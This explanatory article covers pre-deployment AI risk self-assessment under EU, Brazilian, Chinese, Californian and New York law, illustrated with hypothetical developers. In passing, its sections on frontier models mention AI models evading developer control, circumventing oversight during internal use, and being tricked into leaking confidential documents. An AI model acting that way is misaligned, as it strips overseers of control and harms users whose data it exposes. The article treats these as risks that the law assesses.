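# Risk self-assessment before AI deployment: legal duties, voluntary schemes and reduced penalties

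## What a pre-deployment risk self-assessment is

A pre-deployment risk self-assessment is an AI developer's examination of its own product, before outside users get it, to determine which legal rules apply or what harm the product could do. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides for such assessments. Brazil's AI bill makes one kind optional, and many developers have promised assessments that no law requires.

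Leaving risk assessment to developers is practical because they know a system earlier and in more detail than any authority can, and a state that wanted to examine every AI product itself would need a great many examiners. But developers also want to sell their systems, which creates a conflict of interest. Much of the debate over self-assessment is about whether the law should handle this conflict by requiring assessments, rewarding them, or trusting companies to do them voluntarily.

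A provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, other than privately, such as an employer who buys recruitment software. Confusingly, "deployment" is something the provider does, and means making a system or model available to outside users. An employer can take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, alters it substantially, or repurposes a harmless tool for a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

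A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models gives a rough test. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the adapted model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

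### Two assessments for one company

Suppose a company called Norvale has trained a large general-purpose model and sells a recruitment tool that runs on it. Norvale is the provider of both and needs a different kind of self-assessment for each.

For the recruitment tool, Norvale needs a classification assessment, in which the provider works out a system's legal risk category. This involves more reading than testing. Under the AI Act, the category depends almost entirely on the tool's intended purpose, meaning the use that Norvale itself describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Following the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, Norvale would confirm that the tool is an AI system in the legal sense and identify its purpose. It would check whether the tool is a product, or a safety component of a product,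 that EU safety law already covers. Then it would look for the purpose in Annex III, a closed list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment.

According to *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a listed system can still avoid the high-risk category if its task is limited enough that it poses no significant risk of harm. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate such things as their work performance or reliability.

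Norvale's first version only drafts job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has typed in. The European Commission gives almost exactly this tool as an example of an exempt one, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The next version chooses the required qualifications itself, scores applicants' CVs against them and lists the best five first. That version is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose and the ranking would in practice be the recruiter's main input. Norvale also could not avoid this classification by writing "not for recruitment" into its terms of service while its sales material showed recruiters using the tool.

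If Norvale had stopped at the job descriptions, it would have had to complete a short written record before release. The record covers the tool's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exempting condition applies and why, and why the tool does not profile anyone. Norvale would also have had to enter the tool in an EU database. Authorities may demand the record at any time, overrule the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The guidelines that explain these requirements are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. The rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

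The model needs a risk assessment, in which the provider tries to find out what harm a system or model could do and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Norvale has to run experiments for this, because reading alone is not enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the most capable models. Norvale would identify the large-scale risks that its model might create, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and write scenarios of how each might come about. It would analyse each risk by combining outside information (scientific literature, records of past incidents) with tests of the model and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would then compare the result with the criteria for acceptable risk that it had set in its own safety framework. If the risk was too high, Norvale would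 add safeguards and repeat the process, starting with identifying the risks.

Providers who follow the Code build safety margins into the criteria, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The margins allow for the possibility that testers miss some of what a model can do, that new abilities appear after the tests, or that users find ways around the safeguards.

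An official can often discover from the brochure and the written record that Norvale has misclassified its tool. A mistaken risk assessment is harder to catch, because the official would have to repeat the tests or wait for the harm. Even a thorough search for weapons-related dangers in the model would not show whether Norvale's ranking tool marks down women or disabled applicants. A general-purpose model inside a high-risk system can therefore trigger both sets of rules, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

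Classification determines which duties apply. Norvale must assess and reduce the recruitment tool's risks under the Act's high-risk chapter only if the tool counts as high-risk, so a classification error can mean that nobody ever looks for the bias. A separate test applies to Norvale's model. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, the large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Norvale would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It could argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission would decide.

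Several related procedures have similar names. An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of a system's good and bad effects on people's fundamental rights, together with measures to reduce the harm. The Brazilian text that Zanatta and Rielli (2024) analysed in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* requires one from companies that put high-risk systems into circulation, so the system's risk must be classified first. A conformity assessment is a demonstration that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements for such systems, and for some products an outside body must carry it out. In an outside audit, someone independent of the provider examines the system or checks the provider's own assessment of it.

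### What "before deployment" can mean

"Before deployment" can mean before sale, before a company starts using the system itself, or before a major update. A provider who must assess the system at one of these points may not have to at another.

The AI Act's usual trigger is "placing on the market", which means first making a system or model available in the EU, whether by download, through an API or inside another product. AI systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes the provider's own use. If Norvale tests its ranking tool on its own job applicants months before any customer sees it, the classification assessment is already due.

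The scope clause of the amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduced, covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, whereas it also covers AI systems when they are put into service. The Commission has narrowed this gap by counting internal use of a model as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Another clause that Osborne Clarke reproduced excludes research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. So if Norvale's researchers spend half a year using an unreleased model only to help develop its successor, that use may never trigger the Act.

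That matters because some risks arise before a model is sold. Someone can steal the model or an employee can misuse it before it has any customers, and an assessment just before release comes too late for either. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market, and they also run lighter tests at trigger points during development. They choose these points themselves and have to justify them. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a widening of access.

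Updates raise the opposite problem, an assessment that comes too early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's process applies to every major deployment decision, including a significant update to a model already on sale. The provider must repeat the full assessment when its grounds for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, or when the way the model works inside other products has changed substantially. How often this happens depends on how "significant" and "substantially" are interpreted. If Norvale revises its model every few weeks and each revision triggers the full procedure, staff will end up copying the previous month's assessment. If hardly any revisions trigger it, the assessment on file will soon describe a model that nobody uses any more. Samwald and colleagues offer a partial remedy by letting providers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment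 that still apply.

### The legal levers

A legislature that wants Norvale to assess its products has several options, which differ most clearly in what happens if Norvale does nothing.

Where the law requires a risk self-assessment and fines companies for omitting it, a company that skips the assessment commits an offence even if no one is harmed. The fine for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €1 billion, Norvale could be fined up to €30 million.

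If the assessment is optional but earns a penalty discount, as in Brazil's bill, Norvale is free to skip it. Suppose that the ranking tool turns out to discriminate and the authority would ordinarily impose a fine of, to use invented figures, €10 million. With an assessment on file, Norvale might pay €7 million. Norvale benefits from the discount only if the authority finds the discrimination.

A safe harbour goes further than a reduced penalty by shielding a company from some or all liability if it followed a named standard or procedure. EU law has a similar but weaker protection in harmonised standards, which are technical standards whose titles appear in the EU's official journal. A provider that conforms to one is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The first such standard for AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

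The last case is a promise without legal force. Norvale announces that it will assess its models. If it breaks its word, it answers to customers, staff and critics, but no official can fine it. Governments sometimes ask companies for such promises. The AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as a voluntary initiative, invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations in preparation for its full application.

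Legislators can combine these levers, as the EU has done for general-purpose models. The duty to assess systemic risk is binding, but the Code of Practice for meeting it is optional. A provider that declines to sign must show some other way of complying, which the Commission must judge adequate. Signing had a modest reward, because for a year from August 2025 the Commission's AI Office undertook to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines. The Code is not a safe harbour, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As the European Parliament's researchers note, adherence also does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

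### Four positions

Disagreements about self-assessment are mostly about which policy to use and whom it should cover. Some people would require every provider to classify its system, arguing that rules graded by risk are useless until someone has determined the risk level. Others would put the duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, where one failure could do harm on a very large scale. Others would keep assessment optional and reduce penalties for companies that do one, so that careful firms benefit and the rest avoid the paperwork. Some think published commitments are enough, because testing methods change faster than laws can.

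The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether the prospect of a smaller fine leads companies to make assessments they would otherwise skip, and whether voluntary assessment is already standard practice, in which case a duty would add little. They also disagree about whether legal duties change how companies behave or only make them file more documents. Another question is whether anyone can rely on a developer's assessment of its own product, whatever its reason for making one.

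## The case for requiring every provider to classify its system

Risk-based laws put few obligations on a spam filter and many on a tool that ranks job applicants, so a company cannot know its obligations until someone has determined its system's category. Supporters of a universal duty to classify argue that the provider is in the best position to do this, because it designed the system and decided which uses to market it for. They also argue that if providers may skip this step, the strictest obligations may never be applied to the systems that legislators wrote them for.

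CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, argued in a 2026 technical note on the country's AI bill that every provider should have to classify its system. Risk-based regulation, it explains, shifts part of the regulator's work and cost to companies, which have to examine and manage their own risks. In 2024 the Senate made the classification assessment optional for most systems. CGI.br calls this contradictory, because the bill makes companies responsible for managing risk without requiring them to find out what the risk is. The bill also bans some systems outright as posing "excessive risk", so a company that has not classified its product may not know whether it can legally sell it.

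This reasoning shows that someone has to classify the system, but not that the law must require it. If Norvale sold its ranking tool without the safeguards that a law demands of high-risk recruitment tools, it would break that law even if it had never worked out the tool's category. A separate duty to classify would make it an offence to skip that earlier step, and would create a record that an official could request on the day the tool goes on sale. Norvale could then no longer plead that it had never checked the category. Without the duty, the authority would probably learn about the tool only after rejected applicants complained.

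### Article 13 of Brazil's 2023 bill

The Brazilian duty came from a commission of jurists that the president of the Senate set up in 2022 to prepare a draft law. Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023), in *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, describe two stages in the draft. The provider first classifies its system in a preliminary assessment. If the result is high-risk, people with technical, scientific and legal expertise who can work independently must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The regulator would decide when those people had to come from outside the company. A provider that classified a high-risk system too low would therefore avoid the more independent stage.

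Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338 in May 2023. Article 13 of the original text closely follows the jurists' draft and requires the provider of "every artificial intelligence system" to carry out a preliminary assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) gives an English version of this text, which the Senate later changed.

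Norvale would have compared its systems with the bill's prohibitions, such as social scoring by public authorities, and with a list of fourteen high-risk purposes. The list includes recruitment, credit rating, medical diagnosis and border control, and the regulator could add to it. The ranking tool clearly falls within the list. The tool that only drafts job descriptions might too, since the list, unlike EU law, has no exemption for minor tasks. Norvale would also have had to assess its general-purpose model, including the model's intended purposes.

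If Norvale concluded that a system was not high-risk, it had to keep a record and documentation to account for the decision later. The regulator could notify the company and reclassify the system. It could also order an impact assessment to help its investigation, so Norvale might have to produce evidence about the system before the regulator had decided how to classify it. Once the regulator reclassified the system as high-risk, the impact assessment and the other measures for high-risk systems became compulsory.

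The company could also face penalties if its preliminary assessment was "fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful". "Incomplete" matters most, because it is difficult to prove that a company lied. Norvale could be penalised for an assessment that never mentioned the ranking of applicants, even if the company believed its tool was harmless.

### Proposals to restore the duty

*Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* contains the best-developed proposal to restore the duty. It is a briefing by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society organisations, for the Chamber of Deputies committee handling the bill. Under the Senate's wording, an AI agent "may" carry out the preliminary assessment. The Coalizão would change this to "every AI agent shall carry out" one.

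An "AI agent" in the bill is a company or person that develops, supplies or uses a system, not a piece of software. Taken literally, the proposed wording therefore covers more parties than the 2023 Article 13, which bound only the provider. Norvale would have to classify its ranking tool, and so would every employer that bought it. This has some merit because an employer may use the tool in ways Norvale did not foresee, but in most cases the employer's assessment would repeat Norvale's.

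Coalizão Direitos na Rede rejects the objection that a duty would hold back innovation. It argues that a compulsory assessment would not affect innovation at all, because the bill does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. This exemption does mean that university laboratories and teams trying out prototypes don't have to complete an assessment. But the coalition's conclusion is overstated, because a company that has finished its research must still classify each product before it can earn money from it.

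The Coalizão would let sector regulators simplify or waive the assessment for companies such as microenterprises, small businesses and startups. It also insists that small companies selling high-risk systems meet the same requirements as everyone else. Otherwise, it argues, large groups could leave risky development to startups and buy them afterwards. A waiver could undermine this second proposal, because a startup that doesn't have to classify its system may never discover that the full requirements apply to it.

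CGI.br's redraft avoids this problem by allowing simplified assessments but no waivers. It also deletes the paragraph that rewards companies for assessing. The Coalizão keeps that paragraph, so its text would reward companies for doing what the law already required.

When the Senate's final text appeared, the consumer group Idec objected that it "drastically reduces" the safeguards against harm from AI, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Idec also said that dropping the prior assessment weakens the ability to supervise systems and control damage before it occurs. A fine, whether full or reduced, comes only after someone has lost a job or a loan. Idec's objection is strongest for harms of this kind because the victims often cannot detect them. For example, an applicant whom Norvale's tool ranks 200th gets the same message as every other rejected applicant.

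### The narrower duty in EU law

Article 6(4) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a record only from providers who consider a system of a kind listed in Annex III not high-risk, as Norvale did with its job-description tool. The maker of a spam filter would not have to keep one. CGI.br cites this record to show how light a classification assessment can be, because the Act prescribes no method for it.

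Under Article 80, as published by ai-act-law.eu, an authority that has good reason to doubt a provider's classification must examine the system. If the system proves to be high-risk, the authority sets a deadline for the provider to make it comply with the rules. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, as does one that misclassified its system on purpose. A company that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time would pay nothing under this article, though Brazil's 2023 text was harsher on careless providers.

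In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. One amendment would have ended the duty to register these self-exempted systems in the EU database, leaving only the record in the provider's own files. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, quoted in the National Law Review, warning of "an undesirable incentive for providers to unduly invoke this exemption". According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also thought the change would make it harder for deployers to check what they were buying.

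The Commission's attempt failed, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports. The adopted regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, keeps both registration and the written record compulsory but shortens the registration form. Its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes two of the items that providers would have had to enter. In the recitals, which explain their reasons, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

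The Omnibus made a bigger difference by delaying the rules. The classification rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers now apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Norvale launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves the design largely alone, it could sell the tool to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The delay therefore gives companies a reason to release doubtful systems early.

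### China's assessment before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, rely much less on the provider's own view of its risk category. They require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their generative AI service is open to the public and can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

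The Chinese trigger leaves a provider less room to argue that it is exempt. Whether the public can use a chatbot is easy to see, whereas whether a system performs only a "narrow procedural task" under EU law is open to argument. But the Chinese trigger would miss Norvale's ranking tool if Norvale sold it only to employers, and it covers a public chatbot that does little more than suggest recipes. The Chinese rules also serve to control political content. A provider that passes the assessment has satisfied the state about what its service says, which doesn't establish that the service treats people fairly.

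### The incentive to classify downwards

A duty to classify leaves the decision to the party that loses most from a high-risk result. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost Norvale €400,000. If Norvale wrongly calls its tool exempt and the authority finds out, Norvale must pay that sum anyway, plus €100,000 to change a product already in use. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected cost of claiming the exemption is €50,000 before any fine. Fines would have to average €3.5 million per discovered case for the false claim to cost as much as complying. With a one-in-two chance of discovery, an average of €300,000 would be enough.

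Few companies would make this calculation openly. More often, someone in the legal department deciding whether a ranking is "preparatory" knows which answer the sales team wants and finds a respectable argument for it. A written record helps prevent this because a named person has to put the argument on paper, though it helps much less against a company that intends to deceive.

Companies can also try to get the classification they want by adjusting how they describe the product. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider must describe the intended purpose consistently across all its materials, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. A provider whose system has several possible uses must describe each use so that it can assess them separately. These rules make it riskier to adjust the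 description, but only if someone compares the documents.

Another weakness of the European duty is that it applies only to providers who admit that their system is of a listed kind and then claim an exemption. If Norvale decided that its tool was general "workflow software" and not on the list, it would not have to keep a record or enter the tool in the database. This is the most serious kind of downward classification, and it leaves the least trace. The best argument for covering every system, and not just the doubtful ones, is that the 2023 Brazilian text would have required a record even in this case.

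### Whether authorities can check

Everything so far depends on how likely an authority is to check. In the EU, the authorities are behind schedule. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the European Commission which office would be the single contact point for supervision. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. The legislators concede in the Omnibus that delays in standards and national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

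Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including Norvale's recruitment tool. The AI Office can demand documents, enter premises, order access to the system and appoint outside experts. A rival that built the same tool on a model bought from another company would normally answer to a national authority, which might have only just started work.

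A duty can work without authorities inspecting every system, as long as they have a way to choose which ones to inspect. Registration gives them one. Article 80 expressly mentions the EU database as a source for checks. An official can search it for recruitment tools that, according to their providers, perform only "preparatory tasks", and start with those. The 2023 Brazilian article required a record for every system but did not require providers to submit it. The regulator could have asked for the record on any product it knew about, but Article 13 gave it no list of the others. The EU's list is searchable, but it leaves out every system whose provider decided it was not covered by Annex III.

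### The cost to harmless systems

The usual objection is that most AI systems are harmless, so their makers would be filling in forms needlessly. The 2023 bill defined AI broadly enough to include an online shop's product recommendations. The software association ABES wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models, BNamericas reports. That would spare the shop most obligations, but someone there would still have to check that its software was not on the high-risk list, so the real disagreement is over whether the shop should have to record the result.

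CGI.br replies that the assessment can be a simple step in development, in which a company compares what its system does with the legal lists, perhaps using a template from the regulator. A system that is not high-risk, general-purpose or generative would then face few further duties, and CGI.br notes that some of these already exist in other Brazilian laws. The main burden for a harmless system would therefore be classifying it.

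Whether classification takes too much work depends on how many errors it would catch. Suppose each record takes half a working day, and one in 200 reveals a high-risk system that the provider would otherwise have missed. Providers would then spend 100 working days per discovery. That would be justified if the discovery stopped a tool from wrongly rejecting thousands of job applicants, but not if only one record in 20,000 led to a discovery, or if the provider responded only with more paperwork.

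A short form would reduce the work and still keep a record. Every provider would state what its system is for and tick whether that purpose is on the list. Only those who tick "yes" and claim an exemption would have to give reasons. The online shop would need a few minutes to fill in the form. Norvale would have to sign a false statement to pass off its ranking tool as workflow software.

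## The case for a duty on the most capable general-purpose models

A legislature that doubts the value of requiring a risk assessment from every online shop can require one only from the companies whose models could do the most damage. The European Union, California and New York have each passed such a law, and Brazil's Senate kept a duty for general-purpose and generative systems when it made assessment optional for the rest. These laws mainly concern whether the model underlying Norvale's ranking tool, rather than the tool itself, could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network.

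### Why single out a few models

Supporters start with the severity of the possible harm. The California law SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must have contributed to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

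Liability is a weak deterrent when a model could cause more damage than its developer can pay for. If a company worth $2 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its owners can lose only $2 billion, so they have reason to take only the precautions that $2 billion of damage would justify. A duty to assess risk applies before deployment, when no one has been harmed and the company still has assets to lose.

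Cost is another reason to limit the duty to the most capable models. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and a lot of computing time, and costs about the same for large and small developers. If a thorough assessment cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of that revenue, while a startup might have to spend everything it had raised. The California legislators wrote that they wanted to alert the public to severe risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

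The remaining argument is that a flaw in a model can spread to the products built on it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to this kind of spread, describing harm that can propagate "at scale across the value chain". If an attacker can trick Norvale's model into revealing confidential documents, the same trick may work on a bank's customer assistant and a hospital's note-taking software that run on the model. The bank and the hospital normally use the model through an API, so they cannot repair it or examine how Norvale trained it, but Norvale can find the flaw once and fix it for all of them.

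This last argument has a limit, because a product's behaviour also depends on what its maker adds to the model. The hospital may connect the model to patient records and let it send messages, a setup Norvale's testers never tried. Norvale's assessment can spare the hospital some of the work, but the hospital still has to test its own product.

The argument from severity is also weaker than it looks, because dangerous abilities do not stay with the richest companies. In SB 53, California's legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that another law might then be needed. A duty that covers only the largest models also does nothing for someone whose loan application was rejected by a faulty system. It is a reasonable answer to rare disasters, but it can't replace classification rules for the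 systems that make everyday decisions.

### Notification and the Article 55 duties

Article 51 of the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

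Article 52 sets the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. The two weeks will often start before training does, because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance and so know early that they will reach the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category.

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models more widely. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

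Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

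The article does not list tests or set a pass mark, so a careless reader could think that a week of adversarial testing and a memorandum would satisfy it. The Code of Practice supplies the missing detail in its safety and security chapter, which was written only for the most capable general-purpose models.

### From safety framework to model report

A signatory begins with its safety framework, because it has to decide how much risk is too much before it sees the results. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming it. The signatory then reviews the framework at least once a year.

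Every signatory must identify four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Norvale's cyberattack scenario might describe a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to break into a regional hospital's network.

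**Analyse.** Norvale would build a mock hospital network and see how far the model gets. The tests have to show what a determined user could get the model to do. Failure on a single plain request proves little, because a real attacker would rephrase the request, connect the model to hacking tools or retrain it on examples. Analysis continues after release, when Norvale has to monitor how people use the model.

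The framework divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, Norvale's lowest tier might cover a model that explains published techniques, the next a model that helps a novice complete an attack on a poorly defended target, and the highest a model that breaks into a well-defended network unaided. Norvale must describe the safeguards each tier requires and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Otherwise the company would start discussing how to handle the most dangerous abilities only after its model had them, when it had probably also set a launch date.

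If Norvale finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before it continues to develop, release or use the model. It can add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for attack code, or give access only to vetted customers. The rule also covers models already on the market, so Norvale may have to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

Norvale sends the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why Norvale considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report straight away. Norvale updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

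Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which depend on the harm. The first report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

This procedure favours the developer in two ways. Norvale writes the criteria for acceptable risk and then judges its own model against them. It can also release the model without waiting for approval, so officials may still be reading an interim report when the public has been using the model for three weeks. After release, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of the model and require Norvale to restrict or recall it.

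### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced nearly all of it. The amended text (New York State Senate) follows California's closely, often word for word.

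Both laws use two thresholds. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the risk-assessment duties fall on large frontier developers.

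California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it reviews assessments before deciding to release a model. New York's version requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these subjects, while California's requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them.

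Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

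The public therefore gets more information in the two states than in the EU, while officials get less. A signatory of the EU's Code sends the AI Office a detailed report and publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, a journalist can read the same document as the attorney general, although parts of it may be missing.

Neither state's law specifies what a company must do when a risk is unacceptable. The company must comply with its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities, releasing one would break the law. A framework that only promises to "consider further safeguards" is hard to violate, which gives companies a reason to draft vaguely. A company can also amend its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could relax a threshold on 1 March, release the model on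 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. The transparency report would limit the harm, because it must summarise the assessment on the day of release and must not be materially misleading.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy framework in June 2026 that calls for a stronger measure, giving governments the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). With that power, officials could overrule a developer's view that its model was safe enough to release.

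California and New York go further than the EU on internal use, which the AI Act covers only in part. Their laws apply to a large developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it sells the model. The developer's framework must cover the risks of using the model internally, including the risk that the model circumvents the company's oversight. The developer must also send the authorities a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, while in New York a new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the schedule.

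New York also requires something like a licence. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and pays a share of the office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

| | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
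|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties |
| Due by release | Notification, safety framework, full risk assessment, model report to the AI Office | Public safety framework, public report with summaries of risk assessments | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement |
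| Internal use | Covered if essential to a product for others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
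| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large there. Such a company takes in nearly $10 million a week, so if a proper assessment delayed its launch by a fortnight, it could lose more from the delay than from the fine. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU but the same $1 million per violation in California. The American fines could add up if a company broke several rules, but for the largest developers, being publicly found to have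 broken the law probably matters more than the money. The effect of the Code on the size of EU fines is discussed under the case for rewarding assessment.

### One model under three laws

Suppose Calder, a smaller rival of Norvale, had revenue of $600 million last year. It plans to train a model with 3×10²⁵ operations and launch it on 1 September 2027 in the EU, California and New York. It has signed the Code.

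In the EU, Calder's model will pass the threshold a third of the way through training. Calder already knows this when it books the computing capacity on 1 February, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February. If it notifies the Commission on that last day, it must confirm its safety framework by 15 March. It then assesses the four compulsory risks and any others it has identified, and it cannot launch until it has judged them all acceptable. The model report is due on 1 September, but if Calder sends an interim version that day, it has until 22 September to send the full one. It must also meet the general duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and appoint an EU representative if it is an American company.

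Calder doesn't have to do any of this in California or New York. Its revenue is above $500 million, but its model has used only 30% of the computation that would make it a frontier model. Fine-tuning would have to add another 7×10²⁵ operations, more than twice the original training, to reach that threshold. If Calder has never trained anything larger, it isn't a frontier developer, so even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply, although ordinary consumer law might.

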